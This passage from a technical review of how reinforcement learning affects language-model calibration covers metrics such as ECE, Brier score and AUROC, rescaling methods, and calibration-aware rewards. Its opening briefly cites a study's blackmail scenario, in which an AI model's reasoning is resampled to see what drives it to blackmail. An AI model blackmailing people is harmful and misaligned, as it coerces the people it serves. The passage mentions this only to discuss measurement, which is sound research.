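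When the outcome is already settled, evaluators can change a step themselves instead of waiting for the model to sample a different one. *Superficial Reflection or Genuine Thought?* (2025) replaces a step with a corrupted version, has the model rewrite the rest, and counts how often a successful response now fails. A logically required step could score highly on this test despite having no advantage. After the researchers removed steps with low scores, the average score of the remaining steps rose from 0.41 to 0.88, but they tested only ten questions. A score of zero is ambiguous here too, since *Reasoning Models Know What's Important, and Encode It in Their Activations* (2026) found that changing one important step often had little effect, which the paper attributes to the model recovering the answer from other steps.

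Text that the model would not have written can also give misleading results. In the blackmail scenario, Macar and colleagues found that handwritten sentences had small and unstable effects on the outcome, while sentences sampled from the model at the same point had larger effects. The model continued as if the sentence were not there after 24.5% of the handwritten sentences and 11.4% of the sampled ones, but in mathematics it did so after 9.2% of the handwritten sentences and 32.3% of the sampled ones.

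Researchers can avoid handwritten text by forcing a rare continuation that the model could have produced. Bigelow and colleagues create a branch for every candidate next token with a probability of at least 0.05, sample the same number of rollouts from each branch, and weight the results by the branch probabilities. A near-deterministic position has only one such branch, so the cut-off would have to be lower for a collapsed model. In the example with π = 0.95, 50 rollouts from a representative set of alternative steps would estimate the effect of 0.60 with a standard error of about 0.07.

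## Calibration of answer probabilities after reinforcement learning

The share of rollouts that end in an answer can also serve as the model's confidence in that answer, as can the probability of the answer token. The best-known evidence that post-training makes this confidence less reliable is a pair of graphs in OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023). OpenAI gave GPT-4 multiple-choice questions from part of MMLU and compared the probabilities of the four answer letters with how often each was correct. Expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.007 for the base model and 0.074 after post-training with PPO. The two versions scored about the same on average on a separate set of exams, so lower accuracy is unlikely to explain the difference.

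These values look smaller than most of those below, partly because OpenAI binned all four options of each question, not just the chosen one. Suppose the trained model in the running example gives A a probability of 0.997 and A is right 70% of the time. ECE is 0.297 if only the chosen answer counts. If all four options count, a quarter of the predictions are off by 0.297 and the rest by about 0.099 on average, which gives an ECE of 0.149. OpenAI also withheld the details of its training, so we can't tell from the graphs which part of post-training caused the change.

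### Why predicting text produces calibrated answers

Nakkiran and colleagues offer a theory of why base models are calibrated at all. Take a group of questions on which the model gives its most common answer a probability of c, and suppose this answer is right on a share a of them. A simple correction multiplies the probability of every response with that answer by e^τ, then rescales all the probabilities so that they add up to 1. The average log loss over the group changes by

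Δ(τ) = ln(1 − c + c·e^τ) − a·τ

The slope of the loss at τ = 0 is c − a. If confidence is 0.70 and accuracy is 0.60, the slope is 0.10, so a slightly negative τ lowers the loss. The best value, −0.44, lowers confidence to 0.60 and reduces the loss by 0.023 nats per question. If confidence equals accuracy, no value of τ lowers the loss. Nakkiran and colleagues prove more generally that a model is perfectly calibrated in this sense exactly when no correction based on its confidence can lower its log loss.

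Pretraining minimises log loss, so it should already have made any correction of this kind that the network can easily learn. This is an assumption, though weaker versions have been proved. Ease of learning matters here because a language model can only apply the correction one token at a time. It must multiply the probability of each possible next token by 1 − g + g·e^τ and rescale, where g is the chance that a response continuing with that token ends in the most common answer. If the question is the capital of France, g is close to 1 for "Paris", but for "It's" it depends on what the model is likely to write next. The model therefore needs a good estimate of its own answer distribution before it starts writing, but it doesn't need information about which answer is correct.

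The theory predicts that base models should be calibrated when they answer directly. It makes no such prediction for a chain of thought, because a model often can't anticipate where a long calculation will lead. It also doesn't cover training for reward. In the running example, the trained model's log loss is 1.16 nats higher than the base model's, but its average reward is also higher, at 0.698 compared with 0.525. Reinforcement learning therefore favours a change that pretraining would reverse. *Beyond Verbalized Confidence* (2026) likewise notes that the GRPO reward depends only on correctness, so RLVR by itself doesn't train a model to report accurate confidence.

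### Base and post-trained models compared

Nakkiran and colleagues tested these predictions in more than 650 evaluations of base and instruction-tuned models from four families, with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. They used two sets of mathematics problems and two of factual questions, with up to 10,000 questions from each. The prompts asked for a word or phrase, a full sentence or, in mathematics only, a chain of thought. Confidence on each question was again the share of responses that gave the most common answer, this time out of 50. They checked whether that answer was correct and calculated a smoothed version of ECE.

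Nearly all the base models were well calibrated when they answered directly, whether in a phrase or a sentence. Even models with a billion parameters or fewer did well, and the more accurate base models were no better calibrated than the others. Many of the instruction-tuned models were miscalibrated, usually overconfident.

These instruction-tuned models had different mixtures of post-training, so the comparison measures its overall effect. A closer comparison used three versions of Mistral-7B: the base model, one with supervised fine-tuning, and one with both supervised fine-tuning and direct preference optimization (DPO). The base and supervised versions were better calibrated than the DPO version, which was clearly miscalibrated. This fits the theory, because supervised fine-tuning, like pretraining, minimises log loss. *Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models* (2025)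 also shows significant overconfidence in a Llama-3.1 model after DPO.

DPO trains on a fixed collection of preferred and rejected responses, whereas online reinforcement learning methods such as PPO and GRPO repeatedly sample new responses from the model and score them. The Mistral comparison shows that calibration can suffer when training stops minimising log loss, but it covers only one family of models and provides no direct evidence about GRPO.

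### Underconfidence with a chain of thought

Chain of thought also affected calibration, even without post-training. Base models that were calibrated when they answered mathematics problems directly became underconfident when they reasoned first. This is partly because Nakkiran and colleagues measure accuracy by whether a model's most common answer is right. Suppose 60% of a model's rollouts reach the right answer to each question, and the rest end in various wrong answers. The most common answer is then almost always right, so accuracy is close to 100% while confidence is 60%, and ECE is about 0.40. An evaluator who instead scored one random response per question would find an accuracy of 60% and call the same model calibrated.

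For such a model, narrowing the answer distribution improves calibration. If reinforcement learning raises the share of correct rollouts from 60% to 95%, ECE falls to about 0.05. On questions where the most common answer is wrong, the same narrowing makes the model more confident in a mistake. Results for instruction-tuned models with a chain of thought are consistent with this. The models were underconfident on GSM8K, the easier set of mathematics problems, and overconfident on the harder set.

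To test the theory's central condition, Nakkiran and colleagues trained a small add-on to each of five Qwen2.5 base models to predict the model's final answers to GSM8K problems from the question alone, without writing out any reasoning. The add-on imitated the answer distribution well where the model was calibrated. It did badly for chain-of-thought answers and for full-sentence answers from the smallest model, where calibration was also poor. The test doesn't require knowing the correct answers, so an evaluator could use it to predict calibration problems in base models. The theory gives no reason to expect the test to work after reinforcement learning, since a collapsed answer distribution may be very easy to predict and still be wrong.

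Measured calibration depends on the choice of distribution as much as entropy does. In the earlier example where a model reasons its way to A in 70% of rollouts, suppose that 70% of its responses are correct. An evaluator who uses the probability of the final letter finds an ECE of about 0.30, but one who uses the share of rollouts might find that the model is perfectly calibrated. Counting rollouts can't reliably distinguish a share near 1 from a share of 1. If an answer's true share is 0.98, all 50 samples agree 36% of the time, which gives a measured confidence of exactly 1.

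Cao and colleagues use "calibration" in another sense, calling a model calibrated if the entropy of the text it generates equals its log loss on human text. Base models failed this test because their entropy was too high and kept rising as the text grew longer. After instruction tuning, the largest models had too little entropy. A base model can therefore give well-calibrated short answers and still generate long passages with too much entropy.

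### Log-probabilities of correct and incorrect responses

Jin and colleagues studied how confidence changes with entropy during GRPO. They sampled responses from Qwen2.5-Math-7B and compared the average log-probability per token of correct and incorrect responses. Before training, correct responses generally had higher values. After GRPO, the values for both had risen and the gap between them had narrowed.

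They then varied the weight of a fixed entropy bonus. A weight of −0.001, which rewards certainty, made the rise larger and the gap smaller than in plain GRPO. Weights of 0.001 and 0.002 reduced both effects. Across the four runs, those that lost more entropy were more overconfident.

This is a correlation across four runs of one model. Changing the bonus weight alters what the model writes, how often it is right and how far it moves from its starting point, and any of these could affect both entropy and the log-probabilities. Part of the correlation also holds by definition, because lower token entropy means a higher average log-probability for responses sampled at temperature 1.

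It is less clear that calibration got worse. An average log-probability per token doesn't estimate the chance of being right, so its level can't show overconfidence unless it is first related to accuracy. A smaller gap between the averages for correct and incorrect responses also doesn't necessarily make the two groups harder to tell apart. Suppose correct responses average −0.30 and incorrect ones −0.50, with a standard deviation of 0.20 in each group. If both groups are normally distributed, AUROC is 0.76. If training changes the averages to −0.02 and −0.04 and both standard deviations to 0.02, the gap is ten times smaller but AUROC is still 0.76.

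### How accuracy changes ECE

ECE can improve without the model's confidence becoming more informative. Suppose a model has a confidence of 0.99 on every question and answers 80% of them correctly, which gives an ECE of 0.19. If more training raises its accuracy to 95%, ECE falls to 0.04, but the confidence is still 0.99 on every question, so it can't help identify the mistakes.

When a model's confidence is close to 1 on every answer, its expected calibration error (ECE) is approximately its error rate. An overconfident model's calibration error can't exceed its error rate, because confidence can't exceed 1. Nakkiran and colleagues drew this limit on their plots and found that, apart from it, accuracy and calibration error had little relationship in overconfident models.

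Two other measures help. AUROC, defined earlier, is 0.5 in both of these cases. The Brier score is the average squared difference between confidence and outcome:

Brier = (1/n) Σᵢ (cᵢ − yᵢ)²

Here cᵢ is the confidence on question i, and yᵢ is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. Lower scores are better, and a constant confidence of 0.5 scores 0.25. When all the predictions in a bin have the same confidence, the score splits into three parts, where a is the overall accuracy:

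Brier = a(1 − a) + Σₘ (nₘ/n)(confₘ − accₘ)² − Σₘ (nₘ/n)(accₘ − a)²

The term a(1 − a) depends only on accuracy. The middle term measures miscalibration. The last term lowers the score if the confidence levels separate questions the model usually gets right from those it usually gets wrong.

The table compares five hypothetical cases. Where the model has two levels of confidence, it is right on 99% of the easier half of the questions and 61% of the harder half.

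| Confidence | Accuracy | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always 0.99 | 80% | 0.190 | 0.196 | 0.50 |
| Always 0.99 | 95% | 0.040 | 0.049 | 0.50 |
| Always 0.80 | 80% | 0 | 0.160 | 0.50 |
| 0.99 on easier half, 0.61 on harder half | 80% | 0 | 0.124 | 0.80 |
| 0.9999 on easier half, 0.99 on harder half | 80% | 0.195 | 0.196 | 0.80 |

ECE is zero both for a model with a constant confidence of 0.80 and for the model whose confidence correctly separates easier from harder questions. The Brier score and AUROC distinguish the two. But the Brier score also depends on accuracy. For the model with a constant confidence of 0.99, it falls from 0.196 to 0.049 when accuracy rises from 80% to 95%, so it should be compared with a baseline. Always stating the overall accuracy a gives a Brier score of a(1 − a), which is 0.160 at 80% accuracy and 0.048 at 95%. The 0.99 model does worse than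 this baseline in both cases.

A model with confidences of 0.9999 and 0.99 has almost the same ECE and Brier score as one that always has 0.99. Only AUROC shows that the first model's confidence still contains useful information, within a narrow range near 1. The BF16 rounding described earlier can remove this information, because it rounds 0.9999 and 0.999 to the same number.

AUROC also depends on accuracy, because training changes which questions the model gets wrong. Suppose a model has a confidence of 0.9 on 60 right answers and 20 wrong ones, and 0.5 on another 20 wrong ones. Its AUROC is 0.75. If training corrects the 20 answers at 0.5 without changing any confidence, AUROC falls to 0.38, because the mistakes that were easiest to spot by their low confidence are gone and only confident ones remain. Reporting accuracy, average confidence and the baseline Brier score alongside AUROC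 therefore helps.

*Assessing and Mitigating Miscalibration in LLM-Based Social Science Measurement* (2026) shows that ECE can improve much more than the Brier score. It studied the confidence that models state in words or numbers when they label texts. On one dataset, rescaling GPT-5-mini's stated confidence reduced ECE from 0.329 to 0.031. The Brier score fell only from 0.337 to 0.235, slightly better than the 0.25 that a constant confidence of 0.5 would score. The rescaled confidence was close to the right level on average but did little to distinguish correct labels from incorrect ones.

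### GRPO on mathematics and programming

In *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence*, Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B with GRPO, separately on mathematics and on programming. They used the model without its long thinking mode and calculated confidence from token probabilities. Because the starting model had already been through post-training, the results describe the effects of additional reinforcement learning.

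| Benchmark | Accuracy before and after | ECE before and after | AUROC before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 84.7%, 90.4% | 0.075, 0.054 | 0.743, 0.726 |
| AIME 2024 | 27.5%, 42.5% | 0.461, 0.370 | 0.750, 0.736 |
| AIME 2025 | 20.0%, 29.2% | 0.486, 0.469 | 0.796, 0.742 |
| AMC 2023 | 63.2%, 76.1% | 0.204, 0.160 | 0.832, 0.850 |
| AMC 2024 | 49.4%, 63.9% | 0.329, 0.264 | 0.759, 0.693 |
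| LiveCodeBench v5 | 22.8%, 32.0% | 0.482, 0.393 | 0.634, 0.693 |
| LiveCodeBench v6 | 19.6%, 27.8% | 0.458, 0.386 | 0.659, 0.788 |
| HumanEval+ | 90.2%, 94.4% | 0.077, 0.083 | 0.802, 0.821 |

Expected calibration error (ECE) fell on seven of the eight benchmarks, but on all seven, accuracy rose by more than ECE fell. If the model was overconfident throughout, its average confidence must have risen each time, and the improvement in ECE came entirely from getting more answers right. Ma and colleagues also warn that ECE can fall merely because accuracy rises.

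AUROC fell on four of the five mathematics benchmarks and rose on all three programming benchmarks. The largest change in either direction was the rise from 0.659 to 0.788 on LiveCodeBench v6. AIME 2024 has only 30 questions, so its drop from 0.750 to 0.736 is too small to mean much. These results don't support a general claim that GRPO makes confidence less informative. Confidence that the model stated in words did become less informative in mathematics, where its average AUROC fell from 0.609 before GRPO to 0.532 after it, close to chance.

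The absolute levels of calibration error in this study are doubtful. To isolate overconfidence, Ma and colleagues report a positive calibration error, which is ECE restricted to bins where confidence exceeds accuracy. It therefore can't exceed ECE, yet they report 0.505 on AIME 2024 after GRPO, where ECE was 0.370. On HumanEval+, they report 0.083, which is impossible for a model with 94.4% accuracy, since even a confidence of 1 on every question would give only 0.056. The measure also wouldn't remove the effect of accuracy, because it is identical to ECE for a model that is overconfident in every bin.

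Ma and colleagues define confidence as the product of all the token probabilities in a response, and report that its average rose from about 0.88 to above 0.98 during training. For a 1,000-token response, a product of 0.98 requires an average token probability of about 0.99998. The reported values therefore look more like per-token averages or probabilities of a short final answer. A per-token average would have the same problem as Jin and colleagues' log-probabilities, because there is no reason for it to match the chance that the answer is right.

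### Three kinds of training on the same data

Xie, Liu and Yao (2026), in *Know When You're Wrong*, compared training methods more directly. They trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct with supervised fine-tuning, GRPO or DPO for 1,600 steps each, using the same data from seven tasks. On the four classification tasks, they measured confidence as the probability of the chosen label divided by the total probability of all valid labels. On the other three, which covered mathematics and trivia, they asked the model whether its answer was correct and divided the probability of "Yes" by the combined probability of "Yes" and "No".

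| Model | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 78.2% | 0.163 | 0.806 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 82.0% | 0.034 | 0.879 |
| GRPO | 80.6% | 0.135 | 0.809 |
| DPO | 81.3% | 0.117 | 0.785 |

The advantage of supervised fine-tuning is consistent with the theory that minimising log loss produces calibration. The training data also included questions about whether an answer was correct, so the fine-tuned model was trained directly on the judgement that the test measured. GRPO used the same data but barely changed the average AUROC.

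Xie and colleagues state in their abstract that GRPO and DPO degraded confidence, but average expected calibration error (ECE) fell by 0.028 after GRPO. They attribute this fall to higher accuracy, which is consistent with the 2.4-percentage-point rise in average accuracy. The starting model had already been through reinforcement learning, so the experiment can't measure what the first round did.

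The results varied by task. On trivia questions without supporting documents, accuracy was almost the same before and after GRPO (54.2% and 54.4%), but ECE fell from 0.255 to 0.191 and AUROC rose from 0.829 to 0.869. Higher accuracy can't explain these changes, so the model's confidence estimates improved with further reinforcement learning on this task. AUROC rose on all three tasks where the model judged its own answer, from an average of 0.822 to 0.851. On the classification tasks, average AUROC fell from 0.795 to 0.778, mostly because of a drop from 0.750 to 0.700 in sorting news articles. Practice at judging answers may explain the difference, but the experiment didn't test this.

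How an evaluator calculates confidence can matter more than any of these changes. For Gemma-3-4B, another instruction-tuned model, dividing each answer's probability by the total for all valid options raised the average AUROC from 0.538 to 0.748. Without that step, the model's probabilities would seem nearly useless for finding mistakes.

Xie and colleagues also tried using confidence to decide when a model should look something up. The model answered a trivia question and then retrieved documents only if its confidence was below a threshold. The starting model's confidence ranked its answers quite well, with an AUROC of 0.83, but fewer than 6% of its answers had a confidence between 0.1 and 0.9. Raising the threshold from 0.1 to 0.9 therefore increased the share of questions that triggered a search from 25.0% to only 30.6%. After supervised fine-tuning, the same change raised it from 1.6%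 to 83.5%.

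## Restoring usable confidence

After reinforcement learning, a model's confidence can be too high overall, too similar from one question to the next, or both. An evaluator can correct the overall level without retraining the model. If training has erased the differences in confidence between questions, the evaluator has to get them from further training or from another signal about the same answer.

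### Temperature scaling

Temperature scaling chooses the temperature T so that a model's probabilities match its accuracy more closely. The evaluator collects questions that have known answers and weren't in the model's training data, records the logits of the options, and finds the T that gives the lowest average log loss. The evaluator then uses the same T for new questions. *The Well-Tempered Classifier* (2026) notes that users of language models more often set the temperature by hand, to control how varied the text is.

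In the running example, the trained model gives A a probability of 0.997 and the other options 0.001 each, so A's logit is 6.90 higher than theirs. After scaling, the probability of A is

e^(6.90/T) / (e^(6.90/T) + 3)

If A is correct on 70% of similar questions, the log loss is lowest when the probability assigned to A is 0.70, which happens at T = 3.55. The loss falls from 2.07 to 0.94 nats, close to the base model's 0.91. But B, C and D now have a probability of 0.10 each, although B is correct three times as often as D. Training made their logits equal, so their probabilities are equal at any temperature.

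In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) reported early evidence that a single temperature adjustment can repair the calibration of a model trained on human feedback. Their RLHF model was badly miscalibrated, but setting the temperature to 2.5 largely corrected this on three evaluations. They called this a quick experiment and warned that more intensive reinforcement learning might distort calibration in ways that a temperature adjustment can't fix.

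The repair worked much less well for an RLVR model that Luo, Wu and colleagues (2026) studied in *Aligning Language Models with Selective Prediction*. The model answered medical exam questions and stated its confidence as a number. The best temperature, about 47.9, compressed its stated confidences from a range of 0.5 to 1 into a range of 0.50 to 0.62. This temperature isn't directly comparable with 2.5 because it depends on how the program handles a stated confidence of exactly 1. Such a confidence has infinite log-odds, so the program has to replace it with a slightly smaller number. The upper limit of 0.62 implies a replacement only about one ten-billionth below 1. The same problem arises when all 50 rollouts agree or when rounding turns a probability into exactly 1.

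Temperature scaling also can't move confidence in a yes-or-no judgement across 0.5. Suppose a model is 99% confident in every answer but only 30% of them are right. Raising the temperature T lowers the confidence toward 0.5 but never to 0.30, so no finite T minimizes the log loss. *Confidence Reasoning Graphs* (2026), which estimates how likely AI agents are to succeed at their tasks, sets T to 15 when this happens.

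Platt scaling avoids this limit by adding an offset, B. It replaces the log-odds z with A·z + B and fits A and B to labelled data. Isotonic regression is more flexible and fits a step function that never decreases. *Balancing Classification and Calibration Performance in Decision-Making LLMs* (Yaldiz, Spiliopoulou et al.) trained Qwen3 models with GRPO to classify messages as safe or unsafe, then applied both methods to them. It fitted the corrections on part of one dataset and measured ECE on the rest of that dataset and on a different one.

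| Model size | Same dataset, uncorrected | Same, Platt | Same, isotonic | New dataset, uncorrected | New, Platt | New, isotonic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7 billion | 0.122 | 0.062 | 0.048 | 0.202 | 0.109 | 0.128 |
| 4 billion | 0.110 | 0.078 | 0.049 | 0.122 | 0.049 | 0.110 |
| 8 billion | 0.107 | 0.107 | 0.041 | 0.135 | 0.096 | 0.016 |

Isotonic regression worked well for all three models on the same dataset. On the new dataset, it removed most of the error for the largest model but very little for the 4-billion-parameter model. *BALAR* (2026) tested several models on different tasks and found that the best temperatures for two tasks went in opposite directions, so the same model may need its probabilities sharpened on some questions and flattened on others. Evaluators therefore need labelled examples from the task they want to measure.

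### Why rescaling can't raise AUROC

For a single score s between 0 and 1, temperature scaling gives

s′ = 1 / (1 + e^(−z/T)), with z = ln(s / (1 − s))

Both steps preserve order. If one answer has a higher s than another, it also has a higher z and a higher s′, whatever the value of T. AUROC depends only on order, so it stays the same. Platt scaling with a positive A preserves order too, and isotonic regression can only merge neighbouring scores into ties.

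Rescaling can still help a lot if the model tends to be more confident in its correct answers than in its wrong ones. In the previous section's example, a model had a confidence of 0.9999 on easier questions, where its accuracy was 99%, and 0.99 on harder ones, where its accuracy was 61%. Platt scaling with A = 0.90 and B = −3.68 turns those confidences into 0.99 and 0.61. ECE falls to zero and AUROC stays at 0.80. If the model had instead given 0.99 to every question, the best correction would be to replace it with the model's overall accuracy, 0.80, and AUROC would stay at 0.5.

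*From Causal Plausibility to Causal Reliability* (2026) rescaled the Yes and No logits of two models that judged whether one thing directly causes another. Higher temperatures lowered ECE and the Brier score for one of them, Gemma-31B, but hardly changed AUROC for either.

With more than two options, temperature scaling can slightly change the order of questions ranked by confidence. Suppose the top answer has a probability of 0.90 on one question, with a single rival at 0.10, and 0.91 on another, with three rivals at 0.03 each. At T = 2, these become 0.75 and 0.65, so the order reverses. A correction that uses more information than the score can also change the order. The method in *Calibrating Language Models with Adaptive Temperature Scaling* (2024), for example, predicts a separate temperature for each token.

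### Rewards for honest probabilities

A right-or-wrong reward pays the same for a lucky guess as for a well-founded answer. A proper scoring rule instead gives the best average score to a model that reports its true chance of being right. The Brier score is one example. If an answer is right with probability p and the model reports q, the average penalty is

p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = (q − p)² + p(1 − p)

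The last term doesn't depend on q, so the penalty is smallest at q = p.

Reinforcement learning with a proper scoring rule can produce well-calibrated models, but the algorithm matters. In *Uncalibrated Reasoning*, Bereket and Leskovec (2025) trained models to predict the probability of yes-or-no outcomes that were partly random. The reward was a proper scoring rule, the log-probability that the prediction gave to the actual outcome. One task used synthetic data with 20 categories of question, each with its own rate of "yes" answers. In a second task, Qwen3-4B predicted whether reducing the activity of a gene would have a strong effect on a cell. The algorithms tested included PPO and RLOO, a method that compares each response's reward with the average of the others in its group.

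| Training method | Synthetic ECE | Synthetic AUROC | Gene task ECE | Gene task AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 0.239 | 0.75 | 0.292 | 0.69 |
| GRPO without division by the standard deviation | 0.002 | 0.82 | 0.036 | 0.72 |
| PPO | 0.005 | 0.82 | 0.038 | 0.72 |
| RLOO | 0.002 | 0.82 | 0.040 | 0.72 |

A simplified version of their derivation shows where the bias comes from. All responses in a group predict the same event. Suppose their predictions are close to q, with a standard deviation of s. If the event happens, the reward is ln q, which has a slope of 1/q, so the rewards in the group have a standard deviation of about s/q. If it doesn't happen, the reward is ln(1 − q) and the standard deviation is about s/(1 − q). If p is the event's true probability, the average gain from slightly raising a prediction is proportional to

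p/q − (1 − p)/(1 − q) without the division, and

p/s − (1 − p)/s = (2p − 1)/s with it.

Without the division, the gain is zero when the prediction q equals the true probability p, so training settles there. The division cancels q out of the gain, which is then positive whenever p is above 0.5, and training pushes the prediction to the maximum.

On the synthetic data, GRPO gave the highest available probability, 0.99, to categories where "yes" was the more common answer, and the lowest, 0.01, to the others. Clipping did not change this. A reward based on the Brier score produced the same bias in the estimated advantages.

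These results show that miscalibration isn't inherent in reinforcement learning. But removing the division wouldn't necessarily fix ordinary RLVR, because a right-or-wrong reward still doesn't reward the model for reporting calibrated probabilities.

### Training with a Brier term

Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, added the Brier score to the usual reward for correctness. The model writes its reasoning and answer, then discusses its uncertainty and states a confidence q. With c = 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, the reward is

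R = c − (q − c)²

The method is called RLCR, for reinforcement learning with calibration rewards. If an answer is right with probability p and the model states a confidence of q = p, the average reward is p − p(1 − p) = p². This grows with p, so the reward also favors choosing the answer most likely to be right.

Adding a proper scoring rule to a correctness reward doesn't always encourage correct answers. With the logarithmic score, an honest model whose answer has probability p of being correct earns an average reward of p + p ln p + (1 − p) ln(1 − p), which is negative when p is below about 0.65. The model can do better by deliberately giving a wrong answer with zero confidence, which earns a reward of zero. Damani and colleagues saw this in a guessing game, where the model trained with the logarithmic score gave an invalid answer with zero confidence almost every time, so its accuracy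 and ECE were both zero. With the Brier score, accuracy was 34.4% and ECE was 0.02. On real questions, the model trained with the logarithmic version didn't collapse, but a model trained with only the Brier score did, because that reward didn't reward correct answers.

The main experiment trained the base model Qwen2.5-7B on HotPotQA, whose questions require combining facts from several paragraphs, with some of the necessary paragraphs removed so that the model would have good reason to be uncertain. The table compares RLCR with several ways of measuring the confidence of a model trained by ordinary RLVR. The last two columns are averages over six other datasets.

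| Source of confidence | HotPotQA ECE | HotPotQA AUROC | Other datasets ECE | Other datasets AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RLVR, stated confidence | 0.37 | 0.50 | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| RLVR, probability of answer tokens | 0.36 | 0.72 | 0.42 | 0.60 |
| RLVR, linear probe | 0.10 | 0.55 | 0.38 | 0.53 |
| RLVR, separate classifier | 0.07 | 0.66 | 0.24 | 0.58 |
| RLCR, stated confidence | 0.03 | 0.69 | 0.21 | 0.68 |

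RLCR's accuracy on HotPotQA was 62.1%, compared with 63.0% for RLVR. Its confidence was also the most informative on other datasets, although an ECE of 0.21 is still high. The gains were smaller for Qwen3-8B, where ECE on HotPotQA fell from 0.36 to 0.23 and AUROC rose from 0.53 to 0.58.

The reward accounted for most of the improvement. The RLCR model's ECE on HotPotQA was 0.09 even when it stated its confidence without first discussing its uncertainty. Prompting the RLVR model to discuss its uncertainty lowered its ECE only from 0.37 to 0.34.

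RLCR may reduce accuracy more on harder reasoning tasks. Ma and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on mathematics and found that it was 4.3 percentage points less accurate with RLCR than with their own method, DCPO, which matched the accuracy of plain GRPO. They also prove that if a model is overconfident and its confidence is positively related to correctness, an update that improves accuracy tends to worsen calibration. This result is compatible with Damani and colleagues' proof, which describes the best possible end point of training rather than the path towards it.

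DCPO avoids the conflict by applying the correctness reward only to the reasoning and the calibration reward only to the stated confidence. It also compares the stated confidence with the share of correct responses in the group, which is a less noisy target than a single right or wrong answer. Average ECE on five mathematics benchmarks was 0.128, down from 0.435 before training. *RL-ARC* (Lee and Lee, 2026) still describes overconfidence on unfamiliar data and loss of reasoning performance as problems with methods that train for calibration. It proposes using the model's confidence in its reasoning to help calibrate its confidence in the answer.

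Training can also target the order of the scores directly. Luo and colleagues reward correct answers and penalise wrong ones more strongly when the stated confidence ranks high within the training batch. They measured the average error rate as an evaluator accepts more answers, starting with the most confident. On datasets outside the training data, this average was 0.41 for their method, 0.46 for RLCR and 0.47 for RLVR. The advantage depended on a large batch, since their method's average rose to 0.47 with 32 questions per batch instead of 48.

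### Targets from the spread of answers

In *From Entropy to Calibrated Uncertainty*, Jenane, Walha and colleagues (2026) train a model to state the uncertainty that repeated sampling would reveal. They sample several answers to each training question and use the similarities between the answers' embeddings to compute an entropy, which measures how much the answers differ in meaning. Platt scaling converts this entropy into a probability of error, and GRPO trains the model to state a number close to that probability. The model judges answers written beforehand, so this training doesn't change the answers.

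On two sets of trivia questions, the entropy-based targets reduced the ECE of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct from 0.420 to 0.072, while a Brier reward reduced it to 0.157. The difference was much larger on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems that weren't in the training data, where ECE was 0.032 with the entropy-based targets and 0.333 with the Brier reward. The model's confidence ranked answers about equally well with either reward, with AUROCs of 0.82 and 0.83 on trivia and 0.67 on GSM8K.

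GRPO's bias may explain part of the Brier reward's poor calibration. As in Bereket and Leskovec's experiments, all the confidence statements in a group concerned the same fixed answer, so the same outcome determined all their rewards. If the training divided the rewards by their standard deviation, it would have favoured extreme confidence. The entropy-based target doesn't have this problem because it is a probability rather than an outcome of 0 or 1.

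The experiment used one model that hadn't collapsed. If nearly all of a model's samples agree, the entropy is almost the same for every question and the targets contain little information. Evaluators would therefore have to compute the targets from a version of the model saved before the collapse.

### Correcting the decision token

Some systems need confidence from a single token, such as "Safe" or "Unsafe", because asking the model to discuss its uncertainty takes too long. Yaldiz and colleagues use GRPO for the reasoning but train this decision token separately. The training target gives the model's answer a probability of 1 if it is correct and spreads the probability equally over all the options if it is wrong.

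ECE was lower than with plain GRPO in every test, across three model sizes and four datasets. For the smallest model, it fell from 0.244 to 0.160 on common-sense questions and from 0.115 to 0.053 on science questions from outside the training data. Accuracy changed by less than three percentage points in every test. AUROC, measured on the two safety datasets, rose for every model. For the smallest, it rose from 0.57 to 0.78 on the training task and from 0.56 to 0.73 on the new dataset. These figures may be somewhat optimistic, because the researchers chose the version of each model that performed best on the test set.

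Even in theory, this method leaves some overconfidence. If answers of a certain kind are right with probability a and there are K options, the ideal probability for the decision token under this target is a + (1 − a)/K. With two options and a = 0.70, the ideal probability is 0.85, although only 70% of the answers are right. Isotonic regression can correct much of this overconfidence. Adding it after the new training lowered ECE in all six combinations of model and safety dataset, for example from 0.087 to 0.034 for the smallest model on the training task. A KL penalty was a poor alternative, reducing the smallest model's ECE on common-sense questions only from 0.244 to 0.231.

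### Stated confidence and earlier checkpoints

An alternative to reading a model's answer probabilities is to ask how confident it is. *Just Ask for Calibration* (Tian, Mitchell et al., 2023) found that GPT-4's stated confidence was better calibrated than its answer probabilities, even after temperature scaling. But in Damani and colleagues' experiments, the RLVR model stated a confidence between 0.9 and 1 almost every time, and its AUROC was no better than chance. It looked well calibrated on one dataset, CommonsenseQA, only because about 90% of its answers there were right. Stated confidence is therefore a useful substitute mainly when training has rewarded its accuracy.

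Another option is to use probabilities from the model before reinforcement learning. Kadavath and colleagues found that large base models were well calibrated on many kinds of multiple-choice question. But calibration depended on the format, and replacing one option with "none of the above" made it much worse.

An evaluator who uses an earlier version of the model should have it answer without reasoning, or count its final answers over many rollouts. Reading its probabilities after it has finished reasoning doesn't help. Yaldiz and colleagues sampled 64 responses per question from Qwen3 models before GRPO training, and the decision token had a probability above 0.99 in 95% to almost 100% of responses, depending on the model and dataset. Earlier post-training may explain part of this, but the reasoning itself also seems to fix the answer. When the researchers replaced it with reasoning from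 another question that led to a different answer, the model switched to that answer in 92% to 100% of cases, again with a probability close to 1.

The earlier model's confidence also reflects that model's ability before training. If training raises accuracy on a set of questions from 20% to 45%, confidence that matched accuracy before training will be too low afterwards. Rescaling can correct the average confidence, but not the differences between questions on which accuracy improved and those on which it didn't.

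A base model could instead judge the trained model's answer. Kadavath and colleagues showed a model one of its own answers and measured the probability it assigned to "True". Answers with a probability above 0.5 were much more likely to be right. Calibration was poor unless the prompt included worked examples, and showing the model several other sampled answers also helped. With a collapsed model, these samples should come from the base model, since the collapsed model might give the same answer every time. Models of every size could tell right answers from wrong ones more easily when a smaller model had written them. The experiments didn't include RLVR models, so it isn't clear how well a base model would judge their longer reasoning.

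### The course of entropy through a response

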